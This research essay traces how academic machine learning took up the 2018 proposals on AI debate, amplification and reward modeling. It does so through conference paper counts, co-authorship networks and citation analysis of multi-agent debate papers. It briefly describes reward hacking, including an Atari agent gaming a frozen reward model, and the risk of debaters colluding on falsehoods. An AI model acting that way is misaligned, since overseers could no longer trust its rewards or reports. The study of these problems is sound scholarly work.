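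In their recommendations, though, Juric and colleagues cited all three 2018 papers as the most interesting current work on value alignment, and asked whether one could bound the errors and automate the splitting of tasks. They were writing at a university little more than a year after the last of the three appeared, and had found the papers as preprints, the part of the literature that their preferred index covered worst. They also complained that much interesting safety research never reaches peer-reviewed outlets, which makes it harder to share ideas and more likely that people will reinvent them.

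Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defended a broad definition of AI safety on principle. They searched Scopus and Web of Science on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more, including some preprints, by following references from eleven influential works. Screening left 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an agent would let people correct it.

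Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this distribution to show that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that researchers can contribute without accepting arguments about existential risk. By their definition, academic machine learning researchers were working on safety long before 2018. The compilers of the 2020 database would have excluded most of the same papers, because people would have written them anyway. The broad definition is reasonable for describing a field, but the narrow one is better for judging the 2018 papers. Irving, Christiano, Leike and their co-authors were asking for work on how to supervise a system when nobody can provide the right label, a problem that classifiers with noisy labels do not pose.

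### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship instead of citations, reasoning that people cite for many purposes, while writing a paper together is clear evidence of collaboration. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security, from 2020 to 2025. They used 216 keywords to narrow these to 11,831 candidates, then kept the 6,442 that a language model classified as mainly about safety or ethics.

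The network covers the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, and it links any two who had written one together. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1%, so about five out of six links were within safety or within ethics. Two groups of equal size that mixed at random would have a homophily of about 50%.

Safety and ethics researchers are separated, but less neatly than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller scored 51% of the people in the network as having a mixed record of safety and ethics work. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected that closely. Some of the gap seems to come from ethics researchers being loosely connected to each other, not from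 a refusal to work with safety researchers.

Roytburg and Miller's network contains only people who work on at least one of the two subjects, so the 83.1% does not show whether safety researchers collaborate only with each other. A safety paper by a DeepMind researcher and a professor of reinforcement learning would count as a collaboration within safety, even if the professor had never worked on the topic before. Their safety keywords also included "explainability" and "testing" as well as "scalable oversight", so many of the people they labelled as safety researchers were outside the safety community relevant to the 2018 papers.

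### Every accepted paper at three conferences

The most direct evidence on machine learning conferences comes from a 2026 project that classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The project used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, which covered frontier AI and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and everything else. The model placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

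| Conference year | Safety share | Safety papers out of all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The share of safety papers rose about 25-fold in seven years, but hardly any of the rise happened soon after the 2018 papers. From 2019 to 2022, the three conferences accepted 114 safety papers, about 5% of the number they had accepted by 2026. The largest jump was from 2023 to 2024, when the share almost tripled.

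The classifier then sorted the safety papers into seventeen topics. Scalable oversight, the subject of all three 2018 papers, accounted for 164, or 7% of the 2,328 safety papers and 0.3% of all 55,794 accepted papers. That is an average of about seven papers at each of the 23 conferences. Interpretability had 657 papers, four times as many as scalable oversight. There were 457 papers on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults. Even if the classifier had missed half of the papers on scalable oversight, their true share of all accepted papers would be only 0.6%.

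Some of the 164 papers may have little to do with the 2018 proposals. A paper on weak-to-strong generalization is about scalable oversight, but it could build on Burns and colleagues without drawing on debate or amplification. Other papers may draw heavily on the proposals. The count doesn't show what individual papers cite them for.

The compilers also searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgments for safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list they had drawn up. They found such a connection for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and for 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The number of papers without a known connection rose from 4 to 804.

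This is the best sign in any of the counts that safety research has spread beyond the people who started it. The 2019 percentage is based on only nine papers, so one paper changes it by eleven points, but the rise from 4 to 804 does not depend on that percentage. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of connections with organisations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only slightly, to between 17% and 18%.

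It is harder to tell how independent the 804 are. A student may have taken a course run by a safety group, or received advice from someone at a laboratory, without the paper's first page showing it. Counting papers only by the organisation that led them also leaves out the others that took part. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers from all years and had an author on 107. Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of AI safety, was thanked in 120. Under the rule used for the 2018 papers, a university paper with a DeepMind co-author or an Open Philanthropy grant counts as mixed engagement, and such papers are common enough to matter. The fall from 5 of 9 to 150 of 954 also covers safety research as a whole, and may not hold for scalable oversight, where the laboratories have been unusually active.

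### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the share of papers about safety range from under 1% to over 6%, mostly because the studies differed in what they counted and where.

| Study | Papers examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 1.9 million in AI clusters | Eight clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | 0.8% |
| ETO | AI articles, 2017–2022 | Safety broadly, including fairness | 2% |
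| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 at twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety alone, or safety and ethics together | 2.8% or 6.3% |
| 2026 classification | 55,794 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Frontier AI and misalignment | 4.2% |

The 2026 classification uses a narrower definition than ETO's but gives a share twice as high, mostly because it includes the boom after 2022. From 2019 to 2022, its share at the three conferences was 0.7%, well below ETO's figure for roughly the same years. Roytburg and Miller's figures rise because nearly a quarter of the papers they kept came from three specialist conferences on ethics, fairness and security, which supplied less than 2% of the papers they started with.

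The measured growth of safety research also depends on how it is defined. In the 2026 version of Roytburg and Miller's study, the yearly number of papers on safety or ethics rose almost fourfold, from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Over the same period, the narrower count at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose fourteenfold, from 26 to 370.

Two of the studies used language models to sort papers. Roytburg and Miller checked their model against two human annotators on 120 decisions. It agreed with one on 109 and the other on 113, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (111). However, the check covered only papers that had already passed the keyword search, which in a separate test had missed about 9% of known safety papers and 20% of known ethics papers.

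For the 2026 classification, the compilers revised the model's instructions until the results matched their own criteria, and they published its reasoning for each paper. They admit that the line between safety and neighbouring classes is blurred. Titles and abstracts are weak evidence for the cases that matter most here. If a paper makes language models argue with each other and its abstract mentions only better arithmetic scores, it can reasonably be classified as outside safety, even if the method descends from the 2018 debate proposal. A paper can also be counted as safety because its abstract mentions the subject. Once safety became popular, authors had a reason to mention it in the abstracts of papers they would have written anyway, and the 2020 compilers tried to exclude such papers.

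Conference proceedings also leave out much safety research. The 2026 classification would not include any of the three 2018 papers even if it began a year earlier, because none was published at a conference. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers, has a sizeable literature in preprints and blog posts but accounts for only 9 of the 2,328 papers.

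### Growth and its causes

The conferences accepted 31 safety papers in 2021, on all topics together. One would expect more in the years when the 2018 papers were new if they had opened the subject to university researchers. The number grew sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when millions of people began to use language models and the models' failures became a practical problem for companies and a convenient subject for students. Capable open models, company money and public alarm about AI all arrived at about the same time. Any of these could have produced most of the growth without the 2018 papers.

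The topics of the safety papers support the same conclusion. Interpretability, adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards make up 62% of them. Academic work on the first two began before 2018. Toner and Acharya trace adversarial examples to papers from 2014 and 2015, one of which already had more than 6,000 citations, and the most-cited interpretability paper in their clusters is from 2014. Alignment training is more plausibly connected to the researchers who wrote the 2018 papers, but the link probably runs through the 2017 preferences paper and the success of RLHF.

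The 2018 papers may still have had a delayed influence. Researchers may have taken up debate only once language models could carry it out, and the 2024 jump would then include some late readers of the debate paper. The small share of scalable oversight doesn't rule this out, since a few dozen good papers can make a proposal well known even if they are a tiny fraction of 55,794. Distinguishing late readers from people who came to the subject another way requires checking what the later papers cite and which experiments they repeat.

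## How papers on multi-agent debate cite, or omit, the 2018 debate paper

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (May 2023), Du, Li and colleagues at MIT and Google Brain used the word "debate" for something quite different from the 2018 proposal. To get more accurate answers, they asked several copies of a language model the same question, showed each copy the others' answers and let it revise its own. ICML published the paper in 2024, and many groups have since built variants of the method, which researchers call multi-agent debate.

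Only some papers on multi-agent debate cite the 2018 debate paper by Irving and colleagues. Readers have to check the citing sentences to tell whether a paper takes up the problem of supervising AI systems or cites the 2018 paper only because its title also contains the word "debate".

### Three copies and two rounds

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, debating for two rounds. Each copy first answers alone, then receives the other copies' answers and is asked to treat them as advice and update its own. Every copy gets the same prompt, and none is assigned a side to defend.

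In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model correctly finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The other copy gets the number of rubies wrong and arrives at 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, it corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. After one more exchange, it also answers 595.

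On arithmetic problems with six numbers, a single copy of the model got 67.0% right and the debating copies got 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, debate raised the score from 77.0% to 85.0%. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) later reported, in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, that a small open model scored about 90% on the same word problems without debate.

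Three copies also produce three answers, so some of the gain could come from having more attempts. Du and colleagues checked this with a majority vote among copies that never saw each other's work. On arithmetic, the vote scored 69.0%, barely better than one copy, so nearly all of the improvement there came from the exchange. On the word problems, the vote scored 81.0%, which accounts for half of the gain. The other half could be due to chance, because they used only 100 problems and the margins of error were about four points.

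"Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate" (2023) reports that the debating copies of a language model were rather agreeable, and suggests that training on human feedback may have made them so. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Sometimes every copy started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer. Other debates settled on a wrong answer, which the copies then confidently affirmed.

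### Two procedures with one name

| | Judged debate, as proposed in 2018 | Multi-agent debate, as introduced in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Supervise answers that people cannot check unaided | Raise accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Incentives | One debater wins only if the other loses | No reward; the prompt asks each copy to consider the others' answers |
| Who decides | A human judge, or a model that predicts the judge's verdict | The copies, by converging on an answer |
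| Training | The debaters learn from winning and losing | None |

The two procedures treat a change of answer in opposite ways. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who recommend a holiday destination. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer. Irving and colleagues concede that this would be unnatural among people who are learning from each other. Multi-agent debate is meant to get copies of a model to drop their answers for better ones.

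A human judge in the 2018 game can trust an unrefuted claim partly because the opponent stood to gain by refuting it. In multi-agent debate, no debater gains by refuting another, so agreement among them is weaker evidence, particularly when they are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes. Irving and colleagues considered games with more than two debaters, but kept them in opposing pairs so that one debater's win was still another's loss.

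Multi-agent debate also does not help a person who cannot check the final answer. It may make that answer more likely to be right, as a better model would, but it gives the person no new way to tell whether it is right. The lack of training is a less permanent difference from the 2018 paper. Du and colleagues suggested that a model could learn from the answers its copies reach together, and *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) takes up that idea.

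### What the first two papers cite

Du and colleagues introduce their method as inspired by *The Society of Mind*, a 1980s book in which Marvin Minsky described intelligence as the work of many simple agents. Near the end, in their related work section, they call the 2018 paper "most similar to our work" and explain the difference in two sentences. They write that the 2018 proposal was meant to verify the accuracy and safety of powerful AI agents, and that it has agents take turns giving proofs that humans then assess. This account is fair but omits the zero-sum reward and the training, which were Irving and colleagues' reasons for expecting honest answers.

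In the next paragraph, Du and colleagues use the same words, "most similar to our work", for two papers on combining pretrained models. One of them, *Composing Ensembles of Pre-trained Models via Iterative Consensus*, is by the same five researchers, who posted it in October 2022. Judging by its title, that paper is close to the idea of having copies of a language model revise until they agree, so it is the most likely source of the method, ahead of both Minsky and the 2018 paper.

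*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), posted the same month by a second group, came much closer to the 2018 design. It used two debaters and a judge, all of them language models. One debater proposes an answer, and the other is told to disagree and explain why. After each round the judge decides whether the debate has produced a solution. If it has not by the third round, the judge picks an answer from the transcript.

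Liang and colleagues do not include the 2018 paper in their reference list. They started from a different problem, which they named degeneration of thought, where a model reviewing its own answer tends to stick with it even if it is wrong. When asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls around one three times as wide, GPT-3.5 answered three and confirmed this on reflection. In the debate, the opposing side pointed out that the trip around the large circle adds a turn, and the judge accepted four. On 200 such trick questions, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%. Liang and colleagues present debate as a basic feature of how people solve problems, so they had little need for an AI paper to suggest the idea.

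Some results in the multi-agent debate papers are directly relevant to the 2018 proposal, in which a weaker judge oversees stronger debaters. In a translation task, Liang and colleagues had the weaker model Vicuna judge debates between copies of GPT-3.5, then reversed the roles. Professional translators rated the results 3.47 out of 5 with the weak judge and 3.25 with the weak debaters. Liang and colleagues concluded that the debaters matter more than the judge. They did not examine whether debate made the weak judge better at recognising a good translation, which matters for using debate as a form of supervision.

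"Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate" also warns that a model may be an unfair judge. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it preferred the GPT-4 debater's answers by 120 to 77 when that debater spoke first, and by 136 to 52 when it argued the opposing side. The paper interprets this as favouritism, but GPT-4 was also the better model, so the judge may often have been right.

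### Later citations

By 2024, researchers in multi-agent debate were treating Du and colleagues as the field's starting point. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, a theory paper at NeurIPS 2024, Estornell and Liu cite the 2018 paper once, in a list of nine works on what they call iterative collaboration between agents. That description fits most of the nine but not the 2018 paper, where the debaters are opponents. Two sentences later they credit the "preliminary debate framework" to Du and colleagues, who wrote five years after Irving and colleagues.

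*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (Yong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a citation can pass from one paper to another. It describes a recommender system meant to surprise users of the Chinese shopping app Dewu with products outside their usual tastes. A language model guesses a user's hidden interests, and several copies of the model debate whether the guesses make sense. The debate prompt matches one that Du and colleagues published.

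Much of Yong and colleagues' summary of earlier work on multi-agent debate also follows Du and colleagues' text. They write that the 2018 paper introduced "a debate procedure to verify the accuracy and safety of powerful AI agents", and the same thirteen words appear in Du and colleagues' paper. The surrounding sentences list the same kinds of earlier work in nearly the same order. But Yong and colleagues dropped Du and colleagues' sentence about human judges and credited "these approaches" with improving reasoning through communication between language models. A reader who knew the 2018 paper only from this passage would take it for an early version of multi-agent debate. Yong and colleagues most likely took the citation from Du and colleagues' paper rather than from reading the original.

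Chen and colleagues discuss the 2018 design itself. They divide debate methods by the debaters' goals. They class the 2018 proposal and Liang and colleagues' method as competitive, because each debater tries to convince a judge of its own side, and Du and colleagues' method as consensus-seeking, because the models try to agree. Most of the paper's analysis concerns how these incentives affect the information a judge receives. Chen and colleagues also mention supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans as one reason for studying debate.

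Two other papers do not cite Irving and colleagues. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, trace multi-agent debate to Minsky and to papers from 2023. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, omits the 2018 paper even though he knows some of the safety community's work. He cites the 2017 preferences paper for RLHF, a post on the Alignment Forum and publications by the research groups METR and Epoch AI, and he names safety as one of his interests. His main search tool was Elicit, which came from Ought, the nonprofit that had once promoted research on amplification. He may have omitted the 2018 paper because he searched for papers from 2023 to February 2025, so an earlier paper could enter only as background.

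### A sample of seven

These seven papers can serve as a small sample. Two of them, by Du and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, are included because so much later work starts from them. The other five came from searches for papers that analyse, apply, improve or review multi-agent debate. Each paper is classified by its fullest treatment of the 2018 paper. The 2018 paper is absent if it is not cited, listed if it is named without an account of its content, described if its proposal is explained, and used if the later paper's own argument or experiment depends on its design.

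| Category | Papers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Liang and colleagues; Tillmann; Bao and colleagues | 3 |
| Listed | Estornell and Liu | 1 |
| Described | Du and colleagues; Yong and colleagues | 2 |
| Used | Chen and colleagues | 1 |

Seven papers are too few for percentages, and they are not a random sample. The searches may also favour papers that discuss the 2018 proposal, in which case omission is more common than in the table. The count excludes three papers found by searching for the 2018 paper itself, since such papers are bound to cite it. They are the 2025 paper on post-training, *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026). The last lists the 2018 paper as its first reference and Du and colleagues as its second, so researchers in this field still cite the proposal.

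The rule for deciding which work counts as academic also fits these papers badly. Estornell works at ByteDance and Yong at the company behind Dewu, which are neither universities nor part of the safety community. The other five papers, including all three that don't cite the 2018 debate paper, have lead authors at universities.

Researchers who work on judged debate have begun to distinguish it from multi-agent debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who tested judged debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), write that their subject is distinct from multi-agent "debate" (their quotation marks). They describe the multi-agent methods as round-robin discussion with majority voting, and cite Du and colleagues and Liang and colleagues as examples. The description does not fit Liang and colleagues' method, which has a judge and no vote. Chen and colleagues, who classify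 methods by incentives, group it with the 2018 proposal instead. Liang and colleagues had a different purpose and do not acknowledge borrowing anything from that proposal, but they built something similar.

### When multi-agent debate fails

A growing number of papers report that multi-agent debate does no better than simpler methods given the same amount of computation. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICML 2024) compared several debate methods. Chen and colleagues summarise its result as showing that debate can do worse than a single model that answers many times and takes the most common answer. Tillmann found that researchers disagree about how many debaters to use. Several studies report the best results with three or four, while Du and colleagues saw improvement up to seven. He also found that too many rounds usually lower the score, though few of the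 studies he reviewed report margins of error.

Estornell and Liu offer a mathematical explanation. They treat each answer as the expression of an underlying idea, such as a way of understanding the question. A model that reads n answers from other models then weighs each idea like this:

weight of an idea = weight the model would give it alone × P(answer 1 | idea) × … × P(answer n | idea)

If each answer is twice as likely to come from a certain wrong idea as from the right one, three such answers multiply the odds of the wrong idea by 2³, or 8, and ten multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A model that initially rated the right idea ten times as likely as the wrong one would still rate it more likely after three of these answers, but not after four. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical copies of a model grows, the chance that another round changes the leading idea approaches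 zero, and that expected accuracy falls as more of the models share a misconception. Adding models may not help, because models with similar training data are likely to have the same misconceptions. The remedies Estornell and Liu propose include removing near-duplicate answers between rounds.

Bao and colleagues measured the effect of this pressure by having four copies of a model work on 90 competition mathematics problems over five rounds. A copy with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a copy with a wrong answer was to correct it, and the ratio of corrections to abandoned right answers was 0.85. They then added a step in which each copy writes tailored advice to each of the others about their reasoning. The ratio rose to 1.96, and average accuracy rose from 29.8% to 35.4%. Debate without this step still did better than a single copy, which scored 23.1%.

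Chen and colleagues found that competitive debate did much worse than either a single model or consensus-seeking debate. They asked models, alone and in pairs, whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake, and scored them with F2, a measure that penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.1. When the two argued opposite sides before a GPT-4o-mini judge, the score fell to 24.9. The debaters misrepresented the requirements of the task and made overconfident claims. Consensus-seeking debate scored 79.2, and models in it gave up correct objections in order to agree.

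Chen and colleagues borrow the idea of cheap talk from economics for their theory of competitive debate. In cheap talk, people with conflicting interests can send messages without penalty. If each debater will say anything to win, one possible equilibrium is that the judge learns nothing about the truth from the messages. A sensible judge then ignores them and does as well as without a debate. Chen and colleagues present this as a worst case, and accept that other experiments have found informative debates. A real judge can do worse, because the messages may mislead it.

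The 2018 proposal relies on training debaters with rewards, but Chen and colleagues only prompted their models to compete. A low score from prompted debaters shows that current models argue badly for assigned sides, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them that way today. It is much weaker evidence about how models trained to debate would perform.

### The 2018 list of worries

Irving and colleagues gave several pages of reasons why debate might fail, some of which anticipate the newer findings. They thought the debaters should be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Chen and colleagues find that consensus-seeking debate also suffers when one model is much weaker, but because the stronger model gives in. Irving and colleagues also proposed asking the judge for an opinion after each statement, because if that opinion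 is still swinging at the end, the debate has not converged. Bao and colleagues similarly track changes of answer from round to round.

None of the three papers on failure draws on this list. Bao and colleagues don't cite the 2018 paper, Estornell and Liu only name it, and Chen and colleagues cite it for other purposes.

This is a loss for Chen and colleagues because the list contains an objection to their remedy, collaborative debate, in which both models try to give the judge truthful information that the other has missed. With two pairs of similarly strong models, this beat the better single model by 2.6 and 2.1 points over ten runs. Their theory rewards each debater for how much information its message adds about the true answer. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so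 two debaters could collude on false statements that are consistent with each other.

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues only prompt the models to collaborate and can check the results against known answers, so the objection does not apply. It would apply to their suggestion for future work, training debaters with a reward for information. To assign that reward, the trainer must already know the true answer or have some substitute for it. The 2018 paper was written for cases where nobody can check the answer, and in those cases the suggestion only moves the supervision problem into the reward.

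In 2018, Irving and colleagues recommended using the same network for both debaters to keep them equally strong. Estornell and Liu's results suggest a drawback, since two identical debaters will not point out an error they both believe. A reward for winning might push one of them to look harder for the error, but the theorems don't show whether it would, because they describe models that revise their answers without any reward.

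### Borrowed or reinvented

Arguably, the 2018 paper helped to start a large academic literature on debate, but the researchers who contributed to it mostly forgot the idea's safety purpose. Du and colleagues called the paper the most similar earlier work and also called their own method debate. Yong and colleagues then passed on a description that no longer mentioned human judges.

The evidence for separate invention is stronger. The MIT paper followed earlier work by the same five researchers on consensus between models. Liang and colleagues started from the failures of self-reflection, and they name two concurrent papers on debate between models, one of them by Du and colleagues. Three groups had arrived at similar ideas at about the same time, five years after the 2018 paper and within months of ChatGPT's release. By then, unlike in 2018, anyone could pay to query several copies of a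 capable model.

Later researchers reinforced the link between multi-agent debate and Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Smit and colleagues label Du and colleagues' method "Society of Mind" in their results, and *Hear Both Sides* (2026) uses the same name for it as a baseline. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the method in terms of Minsky's book and traces another method, in which different models hold a round-table discussion, to the same book. A student who enters the field through these papers will get the impression that it began with Minsky, although he is probably more of a symbol than a source, since he wrote about agents far simpler than a language model.

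"Reinvention" describes the work of Liang and colleagues better than that of Du and colleagues, whose method lacks the opponent and the judge on which the 2018 proposal depends. Liang and colleagues don't cite that proposal, which does not prove that they had never heard of it, but they could have got the idea of two sides and a judge from courtrooms and debating clubs. The one thing Du and colleagues may well have taken from Irving and colleagues is the name. Only they could say whether they read the 2018 paper before designing their method or found it while writing up the related work.

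Chen and colleagues are the exception in the sample. Their lead author is at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and did the work as an intern at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. None of them lists an AI company as an affiliation, and they thank no safety funder. They examined the incentives of the 2018 game and disagreed with them, which is the sort of academic response its authors had asked for. They took the competitive debate they tested from experiments on judged debate published in 2024, so they needed those experiments, as well as the original paper, to learn of the proposal in a form they could run.

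## What academic work took from the reward modeling and amplification papers

University researchers were already training agents on people's comparisons by 2011, and the 2017 preferences paper extended the method to deep neural networks. Academics can only have taken from the November 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues what it added to that earlier work. Developers of leading language models routinely train them with reward models, which can make the 2018 paper look more influential than it was.

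### From comparisons to a reward

Most people would struggle to say whether a report deserves 7.3 or 7.6 out of 10, but they can usually say which of two reports is better. A reward model turns many such choices into scores. Write r(a) for the score it gives to output a. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring a to b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

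This is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a large difference gives a probability close to 0% or 100%. The formula goes back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In the 2017 preferences paper, Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose the city engineer with the transit report compares two summaries of it, and the reward model scores summary a at 2.0 and summary b at 0.8. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that she will choose a with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to her actual choice. If she chooses a, the penalty is 0.26. If she chooses b, the penalty is 1.46, and training pushes the scores together more than three times as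 hard as it would have pushed them apart if she had chosen a.

If a hundred engineers judged the same pair and sixty chose a, training would move the difference between the two scores towards ln(60/40), about 0.41, because that difference predicts 60%. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This lowers the prediction in the engineer's case from 77% to 74% and caps any prediction at 95%.

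A second model, the policy, then trains by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that score well. For language models, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

objective = average r(output) − β × distance from the starting model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy scores highest by always writing summaries like a, although forty of the hundred engineers preferred b. The policy may also find outputs that score well for bad reasons. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models trained without the penalty often learn to produce nonsense.

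Leike and colleagues give no formula for comparisons. They treat comparisons as one of several forms of feedback, including demonstrations and numerical scores, and leave the choice open. A later paper that uses the formula therefore takes it from the 2017 paper or older work.

### The university work that came first

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the survey's four authors, belonged to one of those groups. In 2009, a system called TAMER had already learned a reward model from people who scored an agent's actions as it acted.

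The other group's next paper was *APRIL* (2012), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as *APRIL* and a successor from 2014. The earlier systems dealt with small problems, such as movements with four degrees of freedom, and modelled the reward as a weighted sum of features that researchers had written by hand. People had to compare whole runs of behaviour.

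The 2017 paper used neural networks instead of handwritten features, and clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs. A contractor needed three to five seconds for each comparison. The researchers gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time. They called this increase in scale their key contribution.

Ideas first moved from universities to the laboratories. Much of what later looked like academic interest in a laboratory method was the older field continuing its work with better tools. This is hard to see because the terminology changed. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the 2017 paper used the term "preference-based reinforcement learning", and the name RLHF came into use only in 2021 and 2022.

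Kaufmann and colleagues also mention "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", a term Christiano introduced in 2016 for agents that receive feedback on only some of their experience. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper written for machine learning researchers, discussed it the same year. Despite this exposure and the support of two well-known safety researchers, Christiano and Amodei, the term did not become established and now seems less common in the literature.

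### What the 2018 paper added

Leike and colleagues made reward modeling the centre of a research programme on what they called the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave as their users intend. They credited the first formal treatment of the problem to a 2011 paper by Dewey, and noted that *Concrete Problems* had already discussed many of the practical difficulties. Their contribution was to bring these problems together and argue that solving them would produce aligned agents.

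"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" sought a solution that would keep working for agents with superhuman abilities. The solution also had to be cheap, because developers have a reason to skip any safety method that costs more or makes their agents worse. The paper assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, much as it can learn to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either.

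The programme listed five challenges:

- **Amount of feedback.** People may not be able to afford enough of it. Leike and colleagues estimated that annotating every film over forty minutes long on the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million.
- **Feedback distribution.** A reward model is reliable only in situations like those it was trained on, and a capable agent will reach new ones.
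- **Reward hacking.** An agent may find flaws in the reward model. In one Atari experiment, an agent trained against a frozen reward model kept improving by that model's measure while its real game score collapsed.
- **Unacceptable outcomes.** There are emails that an assistant should never send, even once in order to learn that they are wrong.
- **The reward-result gap.** An agent with a correct reward may still behave badly, for example because it has not explored enough.

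Leike and colleagues described ten approaches to these challenges, such as giving feedback throughout training and estimating the reward model's uncertainty. They said it was unclear whether developers could overcome reward hacking in practice, and called this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

The other addition was recursive reward modeling, in which trained agents help people evaluate the next agent. Leike and colleagues compared the argument for it to a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps a person train another without the errors growing, then every agent in the chain is aligned.

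Leike and colleagues also borrowed an analogy from the debate paper. Ordinary reward modeling resembles the statement "there is a plan that the user approves". With one assistant, the statement becomes "there is a plan that the user approves whatever the assistant brings up", and each further assistant adds another layer of "there is" or "for every". Logical statements with more layers can express harder problems, so they hoped that recursion would extend reward modeling to tasks people can't judge alone.

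The paper had no new algorithm for other researchers to run, but they could adopt its vocabulary and its reasons for the work while continuing with the experiments of 2017.

### What later papers cite it for

The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues deals mainly with control problems such as games and robots. Its first authors work at universities in Munich and Kunshan. For examples of successful applications, it cites the 2017 paper on continuous control and the NeurIPS 2018 paper on Atari games. It cites the 2018 reward modeling paper for the claim that RLHF is a promising way to improve alignment, then cites Christiano for the view that this is debatable. Both of those sources come from the method's own developers.

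The evidence for reinforcement learning before 2022 is mostly indirect. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) lists the 2018 paper in its references alongside the main systems of the preceding years. These include PEBBLE (ICML 2021), which relabels an agent's old experience so that it needs less feedback, and SURF, which uses data augmentation to get more training data from a small set of human judgments.

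These systems address the first of the five challenges, but that doesn't show they were a response to the 2018 paper. One of the four aims Christiano and colleagues set in 2017 was to use little feedback, and anyone improving on their method would have worked on that anyway. The same applies to *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Uncertainty is on the 2018 list of approaches, but the 2017 system already trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. The 2022 paper also acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, so it would count as mixed engagement at best.

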